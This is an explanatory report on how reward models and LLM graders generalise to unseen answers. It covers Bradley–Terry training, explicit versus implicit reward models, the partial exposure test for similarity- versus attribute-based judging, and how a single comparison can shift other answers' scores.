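# How reward models and LLM graders generalise to unfamiliar answers and reference sets

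## What are reward models, LLM graders and reference sets?

A reward model is a learned system that gives a language model's answer a numerical score, where a higher score means a better answer. An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that assesses answers in text, with verdicts such as "the second answer is better" or "7 out of 10". The term "evaluator" covers both. Every evaluator judges an answer using a reference set of other items: comparisons from its training, an exemplary answer in the prompt, a few graded examples, or the rival answers presented alongside it.

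Developers use reward models and LLM graders because the alternatives have drawbacks. Human raters are slow and expensive. A hard-coded checker can run unit tests on a program or compare a mathematical result with the known solution, but it needs a ground-truth answer or specification, which many tasks lack, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers.

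### What developers use them for

The best-known use of reward models is in training language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Paid labelers wrote demonstrations, and a GPT-3 model was trained to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with higher reward-model scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

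For open-ended tasks, some developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. An LLM grader checks the answer against each criterion, and the results combine into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the drawback of this method is its strong dependence on the quality of the grader.

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and use best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n answers to a question (sixteen, for example) and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers can use the same scores to choose which answers go into a training set.

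LLM graders are also used to rank whole models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chat assistants' answers and found that its verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. This result did much to help LLM graders gain acceptance.

In all these uses, the evaluator is there to assess answers that nobody has rated, which is why its behaviour on unfamiliar material matters so much.

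### Scores, choices and rankings

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes an LLM grader's task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the grader, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The judgement is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2 and listwise when n is larger. The result can be a score for each answer, a choice of the best, or a full ranking. Reward models fit the same scheme, mostly with n = 1.

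Scores convert easily into rankings and pairwise preferences. Converting preferences into scores is harder, because a preference for A over B doesn't show how much better A is. Zheng and colleagues also saw practical trade-offs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models need 45 comparisons and a hundred need 4,950. Scoring answers individually avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the scores tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the grader model changes.

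A benchmark may use several formats. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a listwise version of RewardBench 2, a test of evaluators, in which the grader picks the best of four candidate answers to a question. In the pointwise version, the grader scores each answer separately.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from pairs. A labeler looks at two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, and the reward model has to turn many such marks into scores. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

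P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labelers in 100 would choose A.

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed preferences become probable. For one comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ the loss is

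−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

and training minimises its average over all comparisons. If the labeler did choose A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is about 1.31. The pressure on the scores differs too. Its strength equals the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising labels therefore move the scores most. How a push on one pair carries over to answers outside the pair is a matter of learning dynamics, and a later section takes it up.

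The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. When they instead put all pairs from a prompt in the same training step, accuracy on new data improved.

In the original setting of the Bradley–Terry formula, each item, such as a chess player, has its own strength parameter, and a player who has played no games has no estimate. In reward modelling, most answers occur in the data only once, and, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses, a single network has to produce the scores of all prompt–answer pairs. The reward model can therefore score answers that were not in its training data, but the formula alone does not guarantee that those scores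 are accurate.

### What the comparisons leave open

If we add 100 to both scores in the example, 101.2 against 100.2 still gives 0.73. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions r(x, y) and r′(x, y) equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt x, not on the answer y. They state that equivalent functions predict exactly the same preferences.

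Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so there is one free constant for each prompt, not just one overall. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats what the data can determine as a property of the comparison graph, which links items that were compared with each other. In preference data, this graph has no links between answers to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the related conclusion that a learned reward function's scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the items.

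The standard measure of a reward model, its accuracy on preference pairs held out of training, has the same limitation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which a pair counts 1 if the preferred answer has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy is the average over pairs. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap between two scores, or on any constant added to all the scores for a prompt.

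Whether a reward model's accuracy is good depends on how often people agree with each other. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers behind their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. The models therefore came fairly close to human consistency, though they were tested on new labelers with prompts and answers from much the same source.

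*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how the free constants in current reward models affect which answers are selected. It pooled the answers to 378 prompts, each with four human-rated answers, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This subtraction doesn't change the ranking of answers within a prompt, so it doesn't change pairwise accuracy either. But the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, even though its loss function doesn't constrain the constant. The constant evidently still carried information about quality, which presumably came from the network's internal encoding of prompts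 and answers. This suggests that the parts of a score that the training comparisons leave undetermined need not be arbitrary.

### Four types of evaluator

Developers build an explicit reward model from a language model, which turns text into a hidden representation, a long vector of numbers. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the reward, r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the representation of prompt x and answer y together and u is the vector of weights. Training usually adjusts both u and the network that computes h. When the model judges an answer, it takes only that answer and its prompt as input.

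An implicit reward model has no such layer. It consists of a language model before and after training on preferences, and the score is

r(x, y) = β · [ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give to the answer, and β is a fixed positive number. Say β is 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of answer A from −52 to −40, A scores 1.2. If it raises that of B from −32 to −30, B scores 0.2. B is still far more probable than A, but only the change counts.

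Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from the mathematics of RLHF. Their method, DPO, applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to a language model and produces the implicit reward model as a by-product. The two types of reward model generalise differently even though, as Razin and colleagues emphasise, they can share the same data, loss and initial language model, and differ only in how they compute the score.

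A prompted LLM grader needs no extra training for the task. Developers write an instruction, add the question and one or more answers, and read the verdict from the model's output. The baseline prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) contains only the user's instruction and two candidate answers, and the paper lists a rubric and labelled example pairs among the possible additions. Zheng and colleagues note that strong chat models have often gone through RLHF, so preference comparisons may well have influenced a prompted grader's earlier training.

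Developers make a fine-tuned LLM grader by training an existing language model further on judgements. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus among its examples. The judgements often include written reasons, and they come from human annotators or, as Li and colleagues describe, from a stronger model such as GPT-4. Developers train some recent graders with reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. When it judges, a fine-tuned grader can receive as much information as a prompted one.

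Surveys usually divide these systems into "discriminative" reward models, which output only a number and include the explicit and implicit types, and "generative" ones, which write text first. The categories overlap, since one variant asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

### Four kinds of reference set

| Kind | What it contains | How it reaches the evaluator |
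|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | Pairs of answers with a label for the better one | Before use, through the network's weights |
| Reference answers | An answer to the same question that the prompt presents as correct or exemplary | In the prompt |
| Graded examples | Answers to other questions, with their verdicts or scores | In the prompt |
| Competing answers | Other answers to the same question that also await judgement | In the prompt |

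This report groups the four together for convenience. Researchers study them separately, under headings such as reward-model generalisation, reference-guided grading, few-shot prompting and pairwise evaluation, and have no common term for them. All four supply something to judge a new answer against, and any of them can be unfamiliar or badly chosen.

Reference answers suit tasks with a definite solution. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader marks one student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, and gives partial credit for partly sound reasoning. Reference answers can greatly reduce grading errors. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases without a reference solution in the prompt, and in 3 of 20 with one.

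The same team tested graded examples by adding three sample judgements to the prompt, one where the first answer won, one where the second won and one tie. With these examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, up from 65.0%. The researchers warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

A single prompt can combine several kinds of reference. An automatic test in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave GPT-4-Turbo a question, a reference answer and two competing answers, one of which always came from the same older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301. A fixed opponent like this is an anchor. Whether the choice of anchor affects the final ranking and whether pairwise verdicts are transitive are separate questions.

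The evaluators differ most clearly in how they handle competing answers. A reward model that computes r(x, y) takes only the prompt and one answer as input. If a third answer C is added alongside A and B, the scores of A and B remain 1.2 and 0.2, whatever C is. Those scores depend on the comparisons used to train the model, but not on the other answers being evaluated. When a grader has all three answers in its prompt, C can affect its judgement of A and B, because each word of its verdict can depend on everything in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved an elementary mathematics problem correctly when they posed it alone, but misjudged two answers to the same problem because those answers misled it.

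## How can one tell judging by similarity from judging by attributes?

An evaluator may give a high score to an answer that nobody has rated because the answer as a whole resembles well-rated answers from the evaluator's training. Or it may base the score on one general property, such as correctness, which otherwise different answers can share. Both methods often produce the same score, so the score alone seldom shows which one the evaluator used. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying how people learn categories, and AI researchers have borrowed their experiments.

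The research literature calls judging by similarity exemplar-based and judging by attributes rule-based. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes an exemplar-based decision as one that rests on similarity to known members of a category and draws on many or all of their features. It cites a 1963 study by Roger Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang as an early source. A rule-based decision uses only the few features needed to separate the categories. The two are ends of a continuum, since a learner can use any number of features, from one to all.

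### Adding up similarities

The standard model of similarity-based judgement is the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from earlier work by Medin and Schaffer. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), a handbook chapter, people represent a category such as birds by storing individual examples in memory, and they classify a new object by its similarity to those examples. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, gives the formula. For a new item i, one first adds up its similarity to all the stored examples j of a category J:

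S_J(i) = Σ N_j · s(i, j).

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between i and example j, and N_j is how often the learner saw that example. The probability of putting i into J is that category's share of the total:

P(J | i) = S_J(i) / (sum of S_K(i) over all categories K, including J).

Similarity falls exponentially with distance, s = e^−d. If distance is the sum of the differences on separate features, each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.2, an example that differs from the new item in one feature has a similarity of 0.2, and one that differs in two has 0.04.

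The formula can produce behaviour that looks like abstraction, although nothing in it represents what the members of a category have in common. Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment in which participants learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs by age, education and marital status. Afterwards they gave their most confident ratings to the most typical description for each club, although they had never seen it. They need not have extracted a summary of each club to do this, because the formula, with a single adjustable number, gave the unseen typical description an 86.5% chance of being assigned to its own club, against 78% for members that participants had seen often.

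*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) makes a similar case about language learning, using simulations in which purely exemplar-based models behave like a learner that starts from abstractions. The simulations use invented verb distributions, so they show that this is possible, but not that it happens with real text. Even so, good performance on new but typical items is weak evidence that a learner has found the underlying attribute.

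### The partial exposure test

One can tell the two ways of judging apart only with an item to which they give different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues construct such an item using a design they call partial exposure. Every item has two features, only one of which determines the label, and the learner sees three of the four combinations before labelling the fourth.

The original illustration uses coloured shapes, but the same test works for graded answers. Suppose an evaluator learns that correct long answers and correct short answers are good, and that wrong short answers are bad. If it then has to grade a wrong long answer and judges by correctness, it will call the answer bad.

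If the grader judges by similarity, the generalised context model predicts a different result. The wrong long answer differs from the correct long one in one feature, giving a similarity of 0.2, and from the correct short one in both features, giving 0.04. The total for "good" is 0.24. The only "bad" example is the wrong short answer, which differs from the wrong long one in length and contributes 0.20. The probability of "good" is therefore 0.24/0.44, or about 55%.

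These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the factor of 0.2 in an evaluator. Its exact value matters little because any factor between 0 and 1 puts the probability of "good" between 50% and 67%, as long as both features have the same factor.

An evaluator might also do poorly on wrong long answers because it can't handle long answers at all, or because length is easier to learn than correctness. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore train separate copies of the learner under two further conditions. In "cue conflict", the two features always go together, so either could explain the labels. In "zero shot", the irrelevant feature never varies. The table gives the probability that the wrong long answer comes out as "good", again with the invented factor of 0.2.

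| Training examples | Evaluator goes by correctness | Evaluator goes by similarity | Evaluator goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict: correct long (good), wrong short (bad) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Zero shot: correct short (good), wrong short (bad) | 0% | 17% | No prediction |
| Partial exposure: correct long (good), correct short (good), wrong short (bad) | 0% | 55% | 100% |

The researchers measure the tendency to judge by similarity as accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure. In the illustration, the similarity-based evaluator's accuracy drops 38 points, from 83% to 45%, while the accuracy of the evaluator that judges by correctness doesn't drop. Partial exposure differs from zero-shot training only in adding correct long answers labelled "good". These examples lower the similarity-based evaluator's accuracy even though they fit the correctness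 rule.

As a check, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the procedure on simple statistical learners whose workings they knew. A linear model, which can only use a simple boundary, showed no drop. A Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between data points, showed a large drop, and a small neural network fell in between.

The test detects a pattern of behaviour but doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) reviews a long dispute about that mechanism. Some psychologists regard rule-based generalisation as ordinary similarity with attention fixed on one feature, while others see a separate mechanism.

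The dispute is hard to settle because an evaluator that compares answers with stored examples can behave almost exactly as if it followed the correctness rule. In the formula, if a mismatch in length leaves similarity unchanged and a mismatch in correctness multiplies it by 0.01, the wrong long answer gets 0.02 for "good" and 1 for "bad", so its probability of being good is about 2%.

By contrast, Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Casale and colleagues (2012) in which people sorted lines into categories. They could extend the categories to lines outside the range they had practised on if a simple verbal rule separated the categories, but not if the boundary was hard to put into words. For someone who only wants to know how an evaluator will treat long wrong answers, its behaviour matters most.

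### The wrong attribute

The last column of the table describes an evaluator that judges by a general attribute and still gets the answer wrong. Length is as general as correctness, because an evaluator can apply it consistently to any answer on any subject. So there are three cases to tell apart: judging by overall similarity, by the right attribute and by a wrong attribute. An evaluator that doesn't rely on similarity may still rely on a wrong attribute, such as length.

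How easily a wrong attribute can take hold depends on the training examples. In cue conflict nothing speaks against length. In partial exposure something does, because short answers occur with both labels, and an evaluator that went purely by length would misjudge some of its own training data. Real preference data presumably lie somewhere between these conditions, with long answers more often good but plenty of exceptions.

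It also matters which attribute is easier to learn. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. In cue conflict the network classified only 19.7% of the test reviews correctly, so it mostly relied on the word rather than the sentiment. After zero-shot training it got 84% right, even though none of its training reviews contained the word "film". After partial exposure it got 30.1%.

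The researchers interpret the fall from 84% to 30.1% as evidence of judging by similarity. Given the cue-conflict result, part of the fall probably comes from a bias towards the easier attribute. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, separates the two influences better. Across six pairs of features, such as sex and high cheekbones, accuracy was generally lower after partial exposure than after zero-shot training, and the statistical analysis estimated a gap above zero even for features that were equally easy to learn.

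Blond males are rare in the photographs used in the face experiment. A network trained to recognise males classified 75% of blond males correctly when its training data contained no blond non-males. When the researchers put the blond non-males back in, the figure fell to 60%. If a reward model behaved the same way, adding good long answers to its training data could make it worse at recognising bad long ones.

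Partial exposure introduces a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label, and the networks may have just learned that correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of data with the same correlation, 0.58, and the drop disappeared. This is weaker evidence against the correlation explanation than it looks, because by their own formula every other mixture with that correlation must include some examples of the combination that partial exposure holds back, and such examples would help any learner.

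### Why held-out accuracy doesn't settle it

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. If 100 such answers include 45 that are correct and long, 5 that are correct and short, and 50 that are wrong and short, an evaluator that judges by correctness gets all 100 right. An evaluator that adds up similarities also gets all 100 right if its training data had the same proportions and it always picks the likelier label. An evaluator that judges by length gets 95 right and misses only the correct short answers.

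Noise in the labels narrows the gap further. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the expected scores are 75 for correctness and 72.5 for length, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The set also contains no wrong long answers, which are the ones on which judging by correctness and judging by similarity give different results. A larger sample from the same source would only measure the same three combinations more precisely.

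The film-review experiment is a real example of this. Dasgupta and colleagues kept only networks that reached at least 80% validation accuracy, so every network behind the 30.1% figure had passed an ordinary test.

Judging by similarity is sometimes better than judging by attributes. The same researchers point out that a learner that applies one rule everywhere will overgeneralise when the data contain many rare special cases, and that staying close to known examples helps there. Either way, developers need to know which kind of evaluator they have, and they can't tell from its average accuracy on familiar combinations.

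### Weights and context in 2022

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied the partial exposure test to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer can use information stored in its weights during training and information in its context, meaning its prompt. Evaluators use both when they are trained on comparisons and then given graded examples in the prompt.

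The researchers first trained transformers from scratch on artificial items. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of two features, and the design favoured neither feature. The transformer received 12 labelled items, followed by a query item that it had to label.

To test learning in weights, Chan and colleagues kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the context with items that didn't help with the query. The transformers saw three of the four feature combinations during training. On the fourth, they used only the predictive feature in all ten training runs.

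For learning in context, the team trained the transformers differently. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so a transformer had to read them from the context. The query always belonged to a class already shown there, so judging by similarity and judging by attributes worked equally well. The team then placed three combinations in the context and asked about the fourth. The transformers chose the two candidate labels about equally often, as expected if they compared the query with each example on all features. Random guessing would also have produced a third, unrelated label that was in the context.

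To keep the labels balanced, the researchers showed the counterpart of the wrong short answer twice as often as the others, which complicates the comparison with Nosofsky's formula. In the grading example, doubling that item would lower the probability of "good" from 55% to about 38%. However, they report the same pattern without the doubling, so the even split doesn't depend on it.

Training also changed the transformers' preference for similarity in context. After training on sequences that could be solved only by using the predictive feature, they used that feature on new sequences too.

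Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on web text. The prompts described coloured shapes and gave them nonsense labels, as in "a red triangle is hib". Because the model might already favour colour or shape, they first measured its preference with a control prompt. They repeated two examples several times, a red triangle (hib) and a blue square (fep), and then asked about a blue triangle. The model tended to follow colour. The test prompt added a red square, labelled hib if colour determined the label and fep if shape did. They then measured how much more often the model followed the predictive feature than it had in the control.

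It did so for both colour and shape, so its judgement is partly based on attributes. A habit of repeating the most frequent label can't explain this, because the red square in the example prompts always adds to the count of the label that contradicts the rule. The effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion. Making the transformers trained on artificial data larger did not produce it, so the researchers suspect that it comes from scale combined with the rule-like structure of natural language.

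The language models tested date from 2022 and had learned only to predict text, unlike the chat models and specially trained graders that developers now use as evaluators. The team also didn't test what language models generalise from their weights, since that would have required control over the training data. The clean result for weights also fits poorly with earlier experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks stored everything in weights too but still leaned towards similarity. Different architectures and less artificial features may explain the discrepancy, but it rules out any simple law that models generalise by rules from their weights and by similarity to examples from their context.

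### Later comparisons

Evidence from a real language model makes such a law even less likely. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studied how GPT-J, an open model with public training data, chooses between "-ity" and "-ness" when turning invented adjectives into nouns. The study fitted the generalised context model and a rule-learning model to the relevant words in GPT-J's training data and checked which better predicted its choices.

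The similarity and rule models matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives in "-able" and on those in "-ish", each of which almost always takes one particular ending. They differed only where English usage varies. For adjectives in "-ous", the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J in 70.3% of cases and the best rule model in 65.7%. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

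These margins are modest. The researchers also found that GPT-J's preferences depended on how frequent individual words were, even in the regular classes, which is harder to reconcile with rules. They conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples, which is similarity-based behaviour that comes from knowledge in the weights.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly asked a related question, whether a model generalises better from fine-tuning or from context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either as training data or in the prompt. In one test, the model was given facts about fictional celebrities with the name before the description, and had to find the name from the description. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt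 and close to zero after fine-tuning. The advantage of context was smaller with a larger body of connected facts, and minimal for categories about which the model had seen only one fact.

Reversing a fact takes more than noticing a resemblance, so this result is evidence against the idea that models use context only for crude comparison. But the experiments used only one model and tested inference from facts. They don't show whether the model would judge by one attribute rather than by overall similarity when the two conflict.

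Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, study a task closer to an evaluator's. They used both methods to teach 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages defined by exact grammars. They then tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, some only a few edits away. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the language the model had learned. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new language was close to the old one.

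Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that a model gave to individual strings after each kind of learning. The probabilities were similar while the model had only partly learned the language and diverged as it improved. Learning from context varied a good deal between models and also depended on the symbols used for the language. A finding about graded examples in one grader's prompt may therefore not hold for another grader.

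None of these comparisons repeats the partial exposure test on a current model. According to *LECAT* (2026), there is still too little research on how language models acquire knowledge of categories and learn to generalise it.

### Applying the test to evaluators

No published study seems to have run the partial exposure test on a reward model or an LLM grader. One could have done so under another name, since research on "combinatorial generalisation" and "subgroup fairness" uses similar designs.

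The test would be easy to run on an LLM grader. The prompt would contain graded examples of three kinds (correct long, correct short and wrong short), and the grader would then judge a wrong long answer to another question. The grader would have its own leanings, as the language model did with colours and shapes, so it would also need a control prompt without the correct short examples. But a grader that can already work out the correct answer might ignore the examples entirely, and the test would then reveal little about how it uses them. A later section covers how graded examples affect LLM graders in practice.

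Testing a reward model would take more work because it learns from comparisons rather than labels. Its training pairs could match short and long correct answers with short wrong ones, and the test pair would match a short correct answer with a long wrong one. The experimenter would have to train several copies of the same language model on different selections of pairs, as in the table above. That model's earlier training may already have made length or correctness easier to learn.

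## How does training on one comparison change the score of an unseen answer?

Training a reward model on one comparison also changes the scores of other answers, because a single network computes all of them. For an explicit reward model, a short calculation gives the size of the change. Razin and colleagues use this calculation to explain why explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently. It is also relevant to whether a reward model scores answers by similarity or by attributes.

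### One training step

The calculation assumes that the language model's hidden representations stay fixed and that training adjusts only u, the weights of the linear layer. This is a simplification, though developers have built competitive reward models by training only this layer. An answer with hidden representation h has the score r = ⟨u, h⟩, or u · h in dot notation.

Gradient descent moves u a little in the direction that lowers the Bradley–Terry loss fastest. As before, the push is proportional to g, where

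g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen))

is the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome. The gap between the two scores equals u · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), so it grows, and the loss falls, fastest when u moves along h(chosen) − h(rejected). With step size η, the new weights are

u′ = u + η g (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

An unseen answer keeps its representation h(new), while its score goes from u · h(new) to u′ · h(new). The difference is

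change in r(new) = η g [h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))].

An unseen answer's score rises if its representation is better aligned with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's. Wording affects this change only through the representations, so the score can rise even if the unseen answer shares no words with the chosen one.

Suppose the representation had two entries, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. (Real representations have thousands of entries, and few have such a clear meaning.) The chosen answer is correct and 200 words long, or (1, 2), and the rejected one is wrong and 100 words long, or (0, 1). Their difference is (1, 1). If η g is 0.05, the score of an unseen wrong answer of 300 words, (0, 3), rises by 0.05 × (0 + 3) = 0.15. The score of an unseen correct answer of 50 words, (1, 0.5), rises by 0.05 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.075.

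The unseen wrong answer gains twice as much as the correct one, even if the labeler cared only about correctness. The chosen answer was both correct and longer, so the comparison can't show which quality the labeler preferred. Training raises the chosen answer's score by 0.15 and the rejected answer's by 0.05. Both can rise because the loss depends only on the gap between them, which widens by 0.10.

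### Two readings of the same score

Every step adds a multiple of one comparison's difference vector to u. Over a whole training run, this gives

u = u₀ + Σ αᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where u₀ is the starting value, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers of comparison i, and αᵢ is the total of η g over all steps that used this comparison. Multiplying by h(new) gives the final score of an unseen answer:

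r(new) = u · h(new) = u₀ · h(new) + Σ αᵢ [h(new) · hᵢ⁺ − h(new) · hᵢ⁻].

The sum on the right always equals u · h(new), but the two expressions describe different ways of judging an answer. The sum judges by similarity, comparing the new answer with every chosen and rejected answer from training and giving more weight to comparisons that the model kept getting wrong. The expression u · h(new) judges by an attribute, measured by how far the answer extends along one learned direction, and can be computed without the training examples.

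Suppose that in a second comparison a labeler prefers a correct answer of 150 words, (1, 1.5), to a wrong one of 350 words, (0, 3.5). The difference is (1, −2). If u started at zero and η is 0.1, then η g is about 0.05 for this comparison too. After both steps, u is 0.05 × (1, 1) + 0.05 × (1, −2) = (0.10, −0.05). The wrong 300-word answer now scores 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15. Adding up similarities gives the same result, with +0.15 from the first comparison and −0.30 from the second. The correct 50-word answer stays at 0.075, so it now ranks above the wrong one.

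If some choice of u ranks every training pair correctly and gradient descent continues indefinitely, the direction of u converges to the max-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest vector that scores each chosen answer at least 1 point above the rejected one. Razin and colleagues draw on *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a 2018 paper by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, for this result.

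For the first comparison alone, this vector is (0.5, 0.5), so 100 extra words count as much as being correct. For the two comparisons together it is (1, 0), which gives length no weight. This vector is still a weighted sum of the training comparisons, ⅔ × (1, 1) + ⅓ × (1, −2). As with Nosofsky's formula, adding up similarities can amount to judging by correctness.

For an explicit reward model with frozen representations, then, it makes no sense to ask whether the mechanism is "really" one or the other. The remaining questions about its behaviour are which features move the score and whether they still do so in combinations left out of training, which the partial exposure test checks. Both depend on the training comparisons and the representation. If the representation had a separate entry for each combination of features, such as "correct and long", training on a comparison between two combinations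 would not change the scores of the others.

Similarity in this formula also differs from similarity in Nosofsky's model, where it falls with distance and is greatest for an identical item. Here it is a dot product, which grows with the size of the entries. The first chosen answer has a product of 6 with the wrong 300-word answer but only 5 with itself. After the first step, a wrong 1,000-word answer would score 0.5, more than three times the chosen answer's score. The model can therefore extrapolate far beyond its examples, in a good or a bad direction.

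### Training the whole network

Usually training also changes the network that computes h. For a small step, the change in an unseen answer's score is then approximately

η g [∇r(new) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))],

where ∇r lists how strongly a score responds to each parameter of the model. For the weights in u, the response is simply h, so the earlier formula survives as one part of this expression. The network's other parameters add further terms. Razin and colleagues note that those terms depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret.

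Both readings become less precise. The final score is still exactly u · h(new), but training has also changed h, so the learned attribute no longer comes from an encoding that existed before training. The sum over comparisons still describes each small training step, but the measure of similarity changes from step to step, so two answers that were similar by that measure at the start may be very different by the end.

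This gives training a way to separate correctness from length even if the original representation mixed them up. It could equally strengthen a shortcut. The formula for frozen representations can't predict which will happen, so experiments in which the whole network learns are needed to show how useful it is for real reward models.

### An unexplained gap

Researchers noticed that implicit reward models generalise less well before anyone had explained why. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) built both types from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out data from the same source and on five other datasets.

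On data from the same source as the training data, the explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. For example, when Mistral-7B was trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the explicit version scored 72.3% on familiar data and the implicit version 70.7%. Their averages on the other datasets were 68.1% and 63.2%.

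The team also varied prompts and answers separately. In one test, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but the answers came from newer language models. The explicit model did better in both. Across five settings with a distribution shift, Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

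A gap of this size can matter when a reward model is used in training. In a further experiment, each type of reward model labelled new answers over two rounds of training for a 2-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on a standard test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Does an implicit model have to learn to write good answers?

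An implicit reward model raises an answer's score by making the answer more probable, so it appears to need the ability to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Recognising is often easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is quicker than filling one in. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain why DPO often produces weaker language models than RLHF.

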